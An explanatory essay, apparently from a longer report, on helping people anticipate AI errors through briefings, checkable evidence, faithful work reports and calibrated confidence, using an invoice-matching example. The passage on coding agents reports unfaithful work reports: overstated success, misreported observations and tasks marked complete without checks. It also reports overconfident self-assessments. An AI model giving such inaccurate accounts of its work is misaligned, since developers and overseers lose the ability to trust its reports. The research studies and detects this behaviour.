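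Even real failure patterns may leave out many of a system's errors. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, covering 37.6% of its errors, and one for the newer GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. A person who had learned these patterns perfectly would still be unprepared for most of either model's errors, though other ways of grouping the problems might capture more of them.

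### Whether people learn the lesson

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used examples to try to teach people when to defer to an AI. Their simulated AI answered questions about short passages and was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people each worked through nine examples. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, and then wrote a rule such as "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers". They then took a 15-question test, during which they could reread their rules. For each question, they could answer it themselves or let the AI answer without seeing what it would say.

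Half of the 50 people wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians. The other 11 wrote rules that the researchers couldn't understand. People with accurate rules scored 62.8 on a 100-point measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Some of that difference may reflect ability or effort, since people who write clear rules may also read passages more carefully.

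The taught group as a whole scored 58.2. An untaught group that could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it scored 57.6, so teaching roughly made up for not seeing the answer. Teaching helped people recognize when to answer for themselves, but they still handed the AI many questions that it got wrong, and even people with accurate rules didn't always follow them.

In a follow-up, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a program to find the patterns and write the rules. Teaching people these rules raised their accuracy by 5.2% when they looked for traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect when they answered exam questions with a language model's help.

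Stringham and colleagues suspected that the second test had missed a benefit. A person may learn that the model is bad at statistics and still get the question wrong, because she is bad at statistics too. So they asked 20 people, before and after teaching, whether they would use the model for each question. Eighteen improved at anticipating its failures. But the study had no untaught group for comparison, and people saw the same questions twice, so practice might explain part of the gain.

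The results also varied by subject. On elementary mathematics, people's accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92%. On moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't quite fit the questions. The clerk can apply a warning about invoices with no order number because she can see that the field is blank, but a warning about "unusual invoices" might make her judgement worse.

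People can also discover the pattern in a system's failures for themselves if they see the conditions it is working in. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), people used a computer's advice to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. In one version, the computer was right only 60% of the time and failed under a condition they hadn't been told about. Those who first reviewed the satellites, dust storms and entry angle were better at recognizing where the computer went wrong.

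### Reading a briefing or practising

Reading about a system is quicker than working through examples, but readers may not know how to use the information. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared the two approaches in a study of 60 people who played a surveillance game alongside an AI agent. The person and the agent each flew an aircraft that could identify targets from a safe distance but had to fly within range of a weapon to identify it. The agent's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to give the agent the dangerous work.

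Twenty people read a six-page document about the agent, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with AI models. Another 20 had a practice round with it, and the last 20 had neither. People who had read or practised gave the agent the dangerous work sooner, although the others began to do the same in later rounds. Average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 for readers, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the rest.

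The readers were more cautious. Many left all the risk to the agent, which usually earned about 1,300 points but ruled out a bonus for finishing early. Their caution kept them from the highest scores but didn't lower their average, because many players who tried for the bonus lost more points than they gained. The readers also used the agent's automatic mode less, while people who had practised with it were more willing to let it work alone.

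In interviews, people most valued knowing how the agent chose what to do next and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found its decision formulas too complex to use. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with practice. The clerk could read half a page and then check five old invoices, including one from Northfield that looks right but contains an error.

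### Letting the system apply the pattern

Even someone taught well about where a system fails has to remember the patterns and notice when a case fits one. The system can do this for them by showing its record on similar cases next to each answer. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people, who judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

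To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second model on the AI's past successes and mistakes. It sorted people into groups by features such as age and education, and showed how often the AI had been right in each group.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
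| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Knowing that the AI was right 80% of the time barely helped. Seeing the AI's accuracy on similar people helped about as much as the kind of confidence display that McGuirl and Sarter's pilots used.

Like confidence, accuracy on similar people made people more likely to follow the AI's errors when the figure was misleadingly high. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that half came with such figures. On those four, the odds that people followed the AI were about 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar people as with the answer alone, and 2.8 times as high with confidence. On the four errors with low figures, the odds fell by roughly 40% to 45%. Behzad and colleagues think accuracy on similar people calibrates trust slightly better,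 but the differences between the two displays were not statistically significant.

A system can also use its record to decide when to ask for help. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) studied a program that sorts pictures into ten categories, such as deer and ships. The probability such a program gives its chosen label is usually used as its confidence, but this can be high even when the label is wrong. The researchers trained a second network to predict whether the label was right, with a target of 1 for right labels and 0 for wrong ones.

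Sixteen people worked with both versions in two rounds of eight. For each picture, the program announced whether it needed assistance, and people had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture themselves. Both versions were right on 80% of the pictures. These are the first-round averages for 50 pictures:

| | Ordinary confidence | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
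| Times people stepped in unnecessarily | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

People also reported trusting the version with learned self-assessment 34% more in the first round and 52% more in the second. The participants were all engineers and scientists at one company, and the pictures were clear enough that they could usually supply the right label once they knew to look. The clerk may find it harder to identify the right order.

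This approach could still catch errors that the invoice agent makes with full confidence. A second model trained on the clerk's past corrections could learn that Northfield matches are often wrong even when the number and amount agree. But it would have no basis for recognizing a kind of mistake she had never corrected.

### Trust after a mistake

Advance warning may also keep people from rejecting a useful system after its first visible error. *The role of trust in automation reliance*, a 2003 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues, describes three studies in which students used an automated aid to search pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

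Explaining a failure can help someone repair that particular problem, but telling people in advance where the system fails helps them judge what an error implies about the rest of its work. If the clerk knows that the agent has trouble with Northfield's order numbers, a wrong Northfield match needn't make her doubt its matches for other suppliers. An apology wouldn't tell her that, and a promise to do better might make her check less, which would be safe only if someone had fixed the problem.

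Telling people about an AI's weaknesses doesn't generally seem to put them off. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who read about an AI's weak spots were more accurate, mainly because they relied on it more in other cases. Their opinion of the AI didn't change significantly. In the income experiment, each kind of information about the AI's performance raised the overall odds of people following it by roughly a third. The surveillance game is a partial exception, because people who read about the system's weaknesses used the automatic mode less.

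### Whether more trust is better

Trusting a system more helps only when the system is reliable. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) describes an experiment in which 41 people followed a target-detection aid more often when it seemed to be an "expert" than when it seemed to be a "novice". They were also more likely to confirm the expert's false targets.

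How much people trust a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. Lee and See (2004) write in their influential review, *Trust in Automation*, that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. In the robot experiment, calculated forecasts reduced failures, but the small rise in reported trust was not statistically significant.

An average trust score can be higher after the worse of two messages. Suppose the clerk accepts 90% of the agent's 185 well-founded matches and 80% of its ten guesses. After a good briefing, she accepts 99% of the well-founded matches and only 20% of the guesses, so her overall acceptance rises from 89% to 95%. If the message merely praises the agent instead, she accepts 99% of both. She trusts the agent more after the second message, but she approves almost every bad guess. Warmsley and colleagues likewise say they did not aim merely to inflate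 trust, and they regard the increase they found as a by-product of better calibration.

### New versions and unforeseen tasks

The strongest objection to advance warnings is that they go out of date. A warning that GPT-3.5-turbo is weak at five mathematical skills doesn't carry over to GPT-4o. Suppose an update enables the invoice agent to compare goods, so that it handles missing order numbers well, but also makes it misread invoices that cover several orders. A clerk with the old briefing would spend 50 minutes checking ten matches that no longer need checking, and would have no reason to check the invoices that cover several orders.

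Developers could repeat the tests and write a new briefing for each version. Programs can help by describing patterns in the system's errors, though their descriptions aren't yet fully reliable. Stringham and colleagues tested several methods on patterns they already knew about and rated the descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Simply giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4. The method from the study with the traffic lights never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. Even when a new briefing is accurate, the clerk has to set aside what they learned from the old one.

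A system can also update its forecast during a task. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a robot that compares its observations with its predictions and makes a new forecast when the two differ too much. The invoice agent could likewise make a new forecast if, for example, 30 of the first 50 invoices had no order number when it had predicted about three.

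Tasks that nobody foresaw are harder to deal with. Israelsen and colleagues observe that a designer can't know which assumptions will matter later or list every way they could fail. Checking every assumption might take more computing than the task itself. Their method simulates results instead of relying on such a list, but a simulation can't include a problem that nobody thought to put in it.

Tests can miss even common weaknesses. If the agent gets 10% of handwritten invoices wrong, a test on 20 handwritten invoices will show no errors about 12% of the time. A briefing should therefore give the number of cases behind each claim and list what the tests left out. The clerk can then treat a new kind of invoice as untested instead of assuming the agent handles it well because the briefing doesn't mention it.

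### The briefing for the invoices

Before it starts, the agent might write:

> I am about to match 200 invoices. In a test on 2,000 of last year's invoices, I matched 97.5% correctly, and two kinds of invoice caused nearly all my mistakes. I got 40 of the 100 invoices with no order number wrong. For these, I choose the order with the nearest amount and don't compare the goods, so I will mark the matches "provisional" for you to check. I also got 8 of the 40 invoices from Northfield wrong. Northfield bills the same amount for many orders and sometimes mistypes the order number, so I can't tell when these matches are wrong. I need you to compare the goods on **every Northfield invoice**, even if I report no problem. The test included no credit notes or foreign currencies, so I don't know how well I handle them. These results apply to the version of me installed on November 3, so you would need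 a new test after any update before relying on them.

The request about Northfield is the most valuable part because it leads the clerk to the mistyped order number, which none of the earlier messages pointed out. But she may read it on Monday and forget it by the time she reaches the Northfield invoices on Thursday, so the agent should repeat the warning beside each Northfield match.

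## Giving people evidence they can check

A warning beside each Northfield match shows the clerk where to look, but she still has to find the invoice and the order and compare them. If the agent found both documents and showed her, side by side, the goods listed on each, she would see at once that Northfield had billed for desk lamps and that the order was for toner.

This approach is useful because anything else the agent tells her may be wrong. An agent that picks the wrong order can also misjudge how sure it is, or why a file won't open. Modest wording doesn't help, because "I may have made some mistakes" is as hard to check as "Done." With the two documents in front of her, she can judge the match for herself.

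### The price of a check

A check is worth making if it takes less time than it is likely to save, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the time needed to correct it. If a wrong match takes an hour to correct later, checking each of the 185 matches that the agent considers 99% certain would save an average of 1% of 60 minutes, or 36 seconds. Finding and comparing the documents takes five minutes, so it makes sense for the clerk to accept these matches unchecked, including the one with the mistyped order number.

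Side-by-side documents might cut each check to 20 seconds. She could then go through all 185 in about an hour and save nearly two hours of corrections. Even if she missed some errors, checking would save time overall as long as she caught at least 56% of them. Faster checks would make it worthwhile to review the agent's work, even though its accuracy and confidence are unchanged.

People seem to follow this logic, at least roughly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits and an AI that suggested the right one about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and this route passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

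Seeing the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in the small and medium ones, where it saved people less work. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, probably because people had to trace them onto the maze. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Mazes are a best case for evidence, since every wrong route crossed a wall and anyone can recognize that mistake.

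### What makes an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Checking a route drawn through a maze, for example, is quicker than finding one. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer. But if it labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can't verify the label from that alone, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

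Fok and Weld listed 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public.

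On this account, evidence doesn't have to show how the system reached its answer. The invoice agent matched by order number and amount without looking at the goods, but the clerk can still use the goods to check whether it chose the right order.

### Evidence without the verdict

If evidence helps because people judge it for themselves, adding the AI's own verdict might spoil the effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on people who check facts. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, while people working alone were right 75.1% of the time.

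The researchers then looked at the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. There it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Nine groups saw different parts of its output for these sentences, and a tenth worked without help. These are the main results, compared with no help:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
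| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with quotations significantly raised people's overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The fullest output raised accuracy most when the AI was right, but lowered it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel the gain. Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations may remain useful when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

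They also tested a complete system that used the AI's verdict wherever the AI was confident and, for the other 280 sentences, the majority view of people who had seen the quotations. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when those people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

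When the researchers later returned to the same pool of people, practice had raised accuracy without help from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and the full output with a verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. An experienced clerk who already knows which department orders which goods may likewise gain little from seeing the order.

Two follow-up studies covered more kinds of tasks, including reasoning questions and spotting deception. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. This raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right, but made no significant difference where they were wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, offered three answers with short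 reasons. On questions the model got wrong, people were right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it, though the comparison was observational. Both results fit the finding that answers with reasons don't help people catch errors. Neither study tested showing evidence alone, so it is unclear whether the advantage of doing so extends beyond fact-checking.

### Evidence within reach

People often ignore evidence that takes effort to open. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users of several chatbots pointed at or clicked on sources less than 25% of the time, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers.

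Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Each of the 208 participants judged eight claims, with two documents available per claim, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier research, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Participants in the 2026 study were paid to evaluate the claims, so having the evidence on the same screen may not explain the whole difference.

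Explanations drew people's attention away from the evidence. People opened all the documents 83% of the time when they had no explanation, but only 55% or 57% of the time when they had one, depending on the type. Even with the evidence available, they followed the AI's wrong advice 35.7% of the time. Because everyone in the experiment had the documents, the results can't show how many more errors people would have accepted without them.

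### What coding agents report

Software developers already depend on work reports, in which agents say what they did and found. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines such reports in real conversations between developers and agents.

In one case, a developer told the agent that a program was failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged, and found that the routine threw away every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

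Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support all of it. They analysed 339 such claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of a project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
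| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It blamed one audio component for a silence without testing that component separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported that a new version was healthy, but the health check was of the old one |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem.) Most of these reports followed real work, and many followed real tests. In the first example, the agent had passed 225 tests before it sent the changes to the wrong place.

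Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few very long cases raised the averages. The agent time includes repairs and unfinished work as well as corrections to the report, but not the time the developer spent reading and thinking between messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other conversations.

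Somebody had already noticed each of the 339 claims, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues examined a separate sample of 435 reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%), and two or more in 100. The conversations came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

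### Comparing claims with records

Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, that checks a report before anyone relies on it. It uses a language model to pick out each checkable claim, compare it with the agent's records, and give a judgement with the relevant excerpts. In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning it loads more entries as the user scrolls. FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button instead.

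FaithDetector flagged 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), and 90.93% of the claims it flagged really were unfaithful (its precision). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 88.91%. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.21%. The researchers measured the program's performance by macro-F1, the plain average of these two scores, which was 93.06%.

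The average matters because most claims are faithful. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 test claims were unfaithful, so a program that never flagged a claim as unfaithful would be right about 79% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 44%. The same language model scored 80.42% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, and it found 60% of them.

FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one in eleven of the claims it flagged was faithful. It also can't find an error that leaves no trace in the records, such as Northfield's mistyped order number.

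### What to put beside each claim

Yang and colleagues recommend that when an agent claims success, it should name the file or version the claim concerns, the conditions of any test, the record that supports the claim, and what it hasn't verified. In practice, the agent should support each claim with a command and its output, a change to a file, or a test result.

For the database repair, the evidence would have been a list of the tables that existed after the setup routine ran. The agent would have had to check the database to produce that list, and would have found the tables missing before the developer did. If it couldn't run the routine, it could have reported, "I added calls to the setup routine. I have not checked that it creates the tables." The developer would then have known what to test first.

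*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets a similar standard for changes to a database's structure. An agent that reports such a change should point to the file that makes it, the resulting structure, and a test on a separate database. The evidence should come directly from these sources because an agent writes its progress messages from the material it currently has in view, which may include outdated summaries. A fluent message can match that material and still be wrong about the database.

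*Soei* (2026), a study of coding agents in daily use, found that 57.8% of the to-do items agents marked complete after an edit had no check between the edit and the mark. Many of those edits may have been fine, but a developer who sees only that the items are marked complete can't tell which edits were checked.

An AI system should also state a test's limits when it reports the result. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues tested a plugin with a simulated program instead of the real one. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin froze on the user's next attempt. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, likewise found that correctly reported facts don't guarantee the right verdict. The proposals for better reports are reasonable, but Yang and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested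 how such reports affect readers' decisions.

### Too much to read

Evidence is useful only if people can get through it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive.

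The researchers then tried three shorter layouts. People recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each layout had different tasks and only two wrong answers, so the ranking is tentative. In a final study, a new design based on the list helped 12 people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people with the original display.

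### Who chooses the evidence

An agent that looks for evidence to support its guess will often find some. Several participants in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong answers simply because the agent showed evidence for them. One explained that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Evidence can thus lead people to check less, just as the diagram of a model's reasoning led people to open fewer sources.

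Fok and Weld use another maze to show what selective evidence leaves out. Suppose the question is which of three exits is nearest. A drawing of the route to one exit shows that the route works, but not that it is the shortest. They predict that people would need to see the best route to each exit. By the same reasoning, the agent should show the clerk order 4130 as well as order 4127 for invoice 88.

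Participants also valued being told what the agent had looked for but not found. In the aquarium task, a line such as "Child's price not found, so I estimated it" would have exposed the most common error.

### Expertise and tasks with no quick test

People can check an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like. The clerk can tell lamps from toner, but she wouldn't understand a list of database commands. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) likewise notes that software tests may not suit the user's expertise, and proposes that agents choose evidence to fit both the task and the person.

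Experts also take shortcuts when they check an agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers often judged the work by the quality of the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They also left much of the verification to automated tests. Both shortcuts save effort, but a plan only describes what the agent intended to do.

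For some tasks, the agent has no evidence that is easy to check. If the clerk asks which supplier will be the most reliable next year, the agent can show her past deliveries, but nothing can confirm the answer until next year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that slow feedback and scarce expertise make verification more expensive, sometimes too expensive to be worth doing even where it is possible. It also predicts that economic pressure will lead people to use the unverified work anyway. In such cases, the clerk has to rely on the agent's confidence and past record.

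### The report for the invoices

On this view, the agent might write:

> I matched 195 of the 200 invoices in a draft ledger and have not paid any. The table shows exact copies of the goods descriptions from each invoice and its order side by side, with links to both documents. **I have not judged whether the descriptions agree.** For 185 invoices, the supplier, order number and amount agree. The other 10 have no order number, so I chose the order with the closest amount, and the table also shows the next closest. I could not open the files for the remaining 5 invoices (23, 61, 97, 134 and 176), and the log contains the error message for each. **I have not checked** whether the goods arrived or whether anyone has already paid these invoices.

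Three lines of the table might be:

| Invoice | Order | Amount invoiced | Amount ordered | Goods invoiced | Goods ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (Northfield) | 4093 | $640 | $640 | 8 desk lamps | 10 toner cartridges |
| 88 | 4127 (chosen) | $1,000 | $990 | 25 boxes of A3 paper | 40 boxes of A4 paper |
| 88 | 4130 (next nearest) | $1,000 | $1,011 | 25 boxes of A3 paper | 25 boxes of A3 paper |

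The clerk can see that invoice 45 has the wrong order number and that invoice 88 probably belongs to order 4130. She doesn't need to know how the agent works or how sure it was.

The clerk does have to stay attentive. Nearly all the lines will be fine, and checking 195 invoices at 20 seconds each takes 65 minutes, about twice Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective attention. She would do better to check the table in several sittings, starting with the Northfield invoices, the ten guesses and the largest amounts.

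## Whether AI systems know and report that they have failed

The clerk would start with the ten guesses because the agent marked them as guesses. If the agent had entered them in the table like any other match, she might have reached them last, when her attention was fading. Percentages, deferrals and explanations depend even more on the agent noticing and reporting that something is wrong.

An agent can fail to recognize its own error or fail to report it, and the remedies differ. If it can't tell a guess from a sound match, it needs a better estimate of its own errors, and asking it to be more honest won't help. But if its log shows that it guessed and its report leaves this out, the fault is in the reporting.

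### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next, and the probability it gave to its own answer is one measure of its confidence. If the invoice agent gives "4127" a probability of 0.7 and "4130" a probability of 0.2, it is 70% confident in order 4127. The model already calculates these probabilities, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but they can be far from how often the model is right. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compared models that make decisions inside agents. One was 98% confident on average and right 79% of the time, while another was 51% confident and right 78% of the time. For Cygnet, a model whose recipe includes a calibration step, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 2.6 points. The probability of a longer answer also depends on its wording, so a model that is sure of the order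 but could phrase its answer in five ways may give each phrasing a low probability.

Researchers can also ask the model how likely it is to get a single answer or a whole task right. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of tasks done by typing commands, asked each model five times before each task and averaged its estimates. But the model generates these estimates as text, and they may have little to do with how it reaches its answers.

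The remaining common method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If the agent picks order 4127 in six of ten attempts, its confidence is 60%. Ten attempts take ten times as much computation as one, and the method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. The agent would match the mistyped Northfield invoice to order 4093 in all ten attempts.

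### Overconfident but still informative

To check calibration, researchers group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average with the share that came true. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this with unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. Thirteen turned out to be already solved or badly stated. These are the results for the other 87:

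| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is (42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) ÷ 87, or about 51 points. The model solved nine problems, which is remarkable for open problems, but its stated confidence implied about 54. It would have scored better on a standard measure of accuracy by stating 50% for every problem.

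The figures did rank the problems fairly well. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher figure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Four of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70.

Overconfidence is much easier to correct than poor ranking. Anyone with enough past results can read "80%" as "about 40%", but no correction can separate good matches from bad ones that have the same figure. The experiment may also exaggerate the model's overconfidence because the model chose the problems itself, and choosing problems with optimistic estimates tends to select those whose estimates are too optimistic.

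### Confidence on office and coding work

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on 41 finance and insurance questions, asking each question three times. The models had to search for the answers in a folder that mixed useful documents with irrelevant ones. GPT-5.6-sol was at least 90% confident in nearly all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.4%, but 81.4% of them were correct. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to its accuracy. In the same range, its confidence averaged 93.5% and 88.9% of its answers were correct. Of the six answers it rated below 60%, only one was correct.

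Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers came with confidence of 80% or more. However, the automatic marking rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", and provisional corrections lower the share to about 50%. Either way, a clerk who checked only the low-confidence answers would miss many of the errors.

AI systems can overrate or underrate their own work. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. Of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol was also too optimistic, predicting scores in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50%, while Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. On one program, both newer models recognized that the work had gone badly but still predicted scores of about 70%, when their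 actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

Buyers can't easily look up how well calibrated a model is. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the reports that companies published with major models after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the reports included a measure of calibration.

### Judging a long task before, during and after

A task with many steps gives an agent more chances to notice trouble, so its estimates of its chance of success ought to improve as it works. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software problems with three models from late 2025. A separate copy of the same model, which could read the files but not run the tests, estimated the chance of success.

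| Model | Problems solved | Average estimate after the work | Ranking before the work | Ranking after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

The ranking columns show how often a success got a higher estimate than a failure, so random guessing would give 50%. All three models ranked the problems slightly better before seeing any solution than after reading one. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a tidy solution distracts the model from what made the problem hard. In one case, a model's estimate rose from 45% to 82% after it read a sensible-looking solution that was wrong.

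Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell just as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop was not a sign of failure. Calling in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted nearly every attempt.

Models were less overconfident when asked to look for bugs than when asked whether a solution was correct. One reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being right. Another, told to look for bugs, traced the new data through the program, found that another part would drop it, and gave the change a 25% chance. For the Gemini and Claude models, asking for bugs lowered the estimates more on failed attempts than on successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. For the GPT model, it lowered both equally. A standard statistical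 correction reduced the GPT model's calibration error much further, from 42 points to 1, but did not improve its poor ranking.

Training can help a model estimate its chances of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state, at every step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. After each attempt, the agent received a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is its stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.76, while stating 100% gives 0.60.

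In a simulated household, training cut an agent's calibration error from 42 points to less than 12 without making it worse at its tasks. The trained agent could recognize from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. An invoice agent trained this way might learn that missing order numbers are risky, which the clerk already knows, but not which four of its ten guesses are wrong.

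### Files the agents never opened

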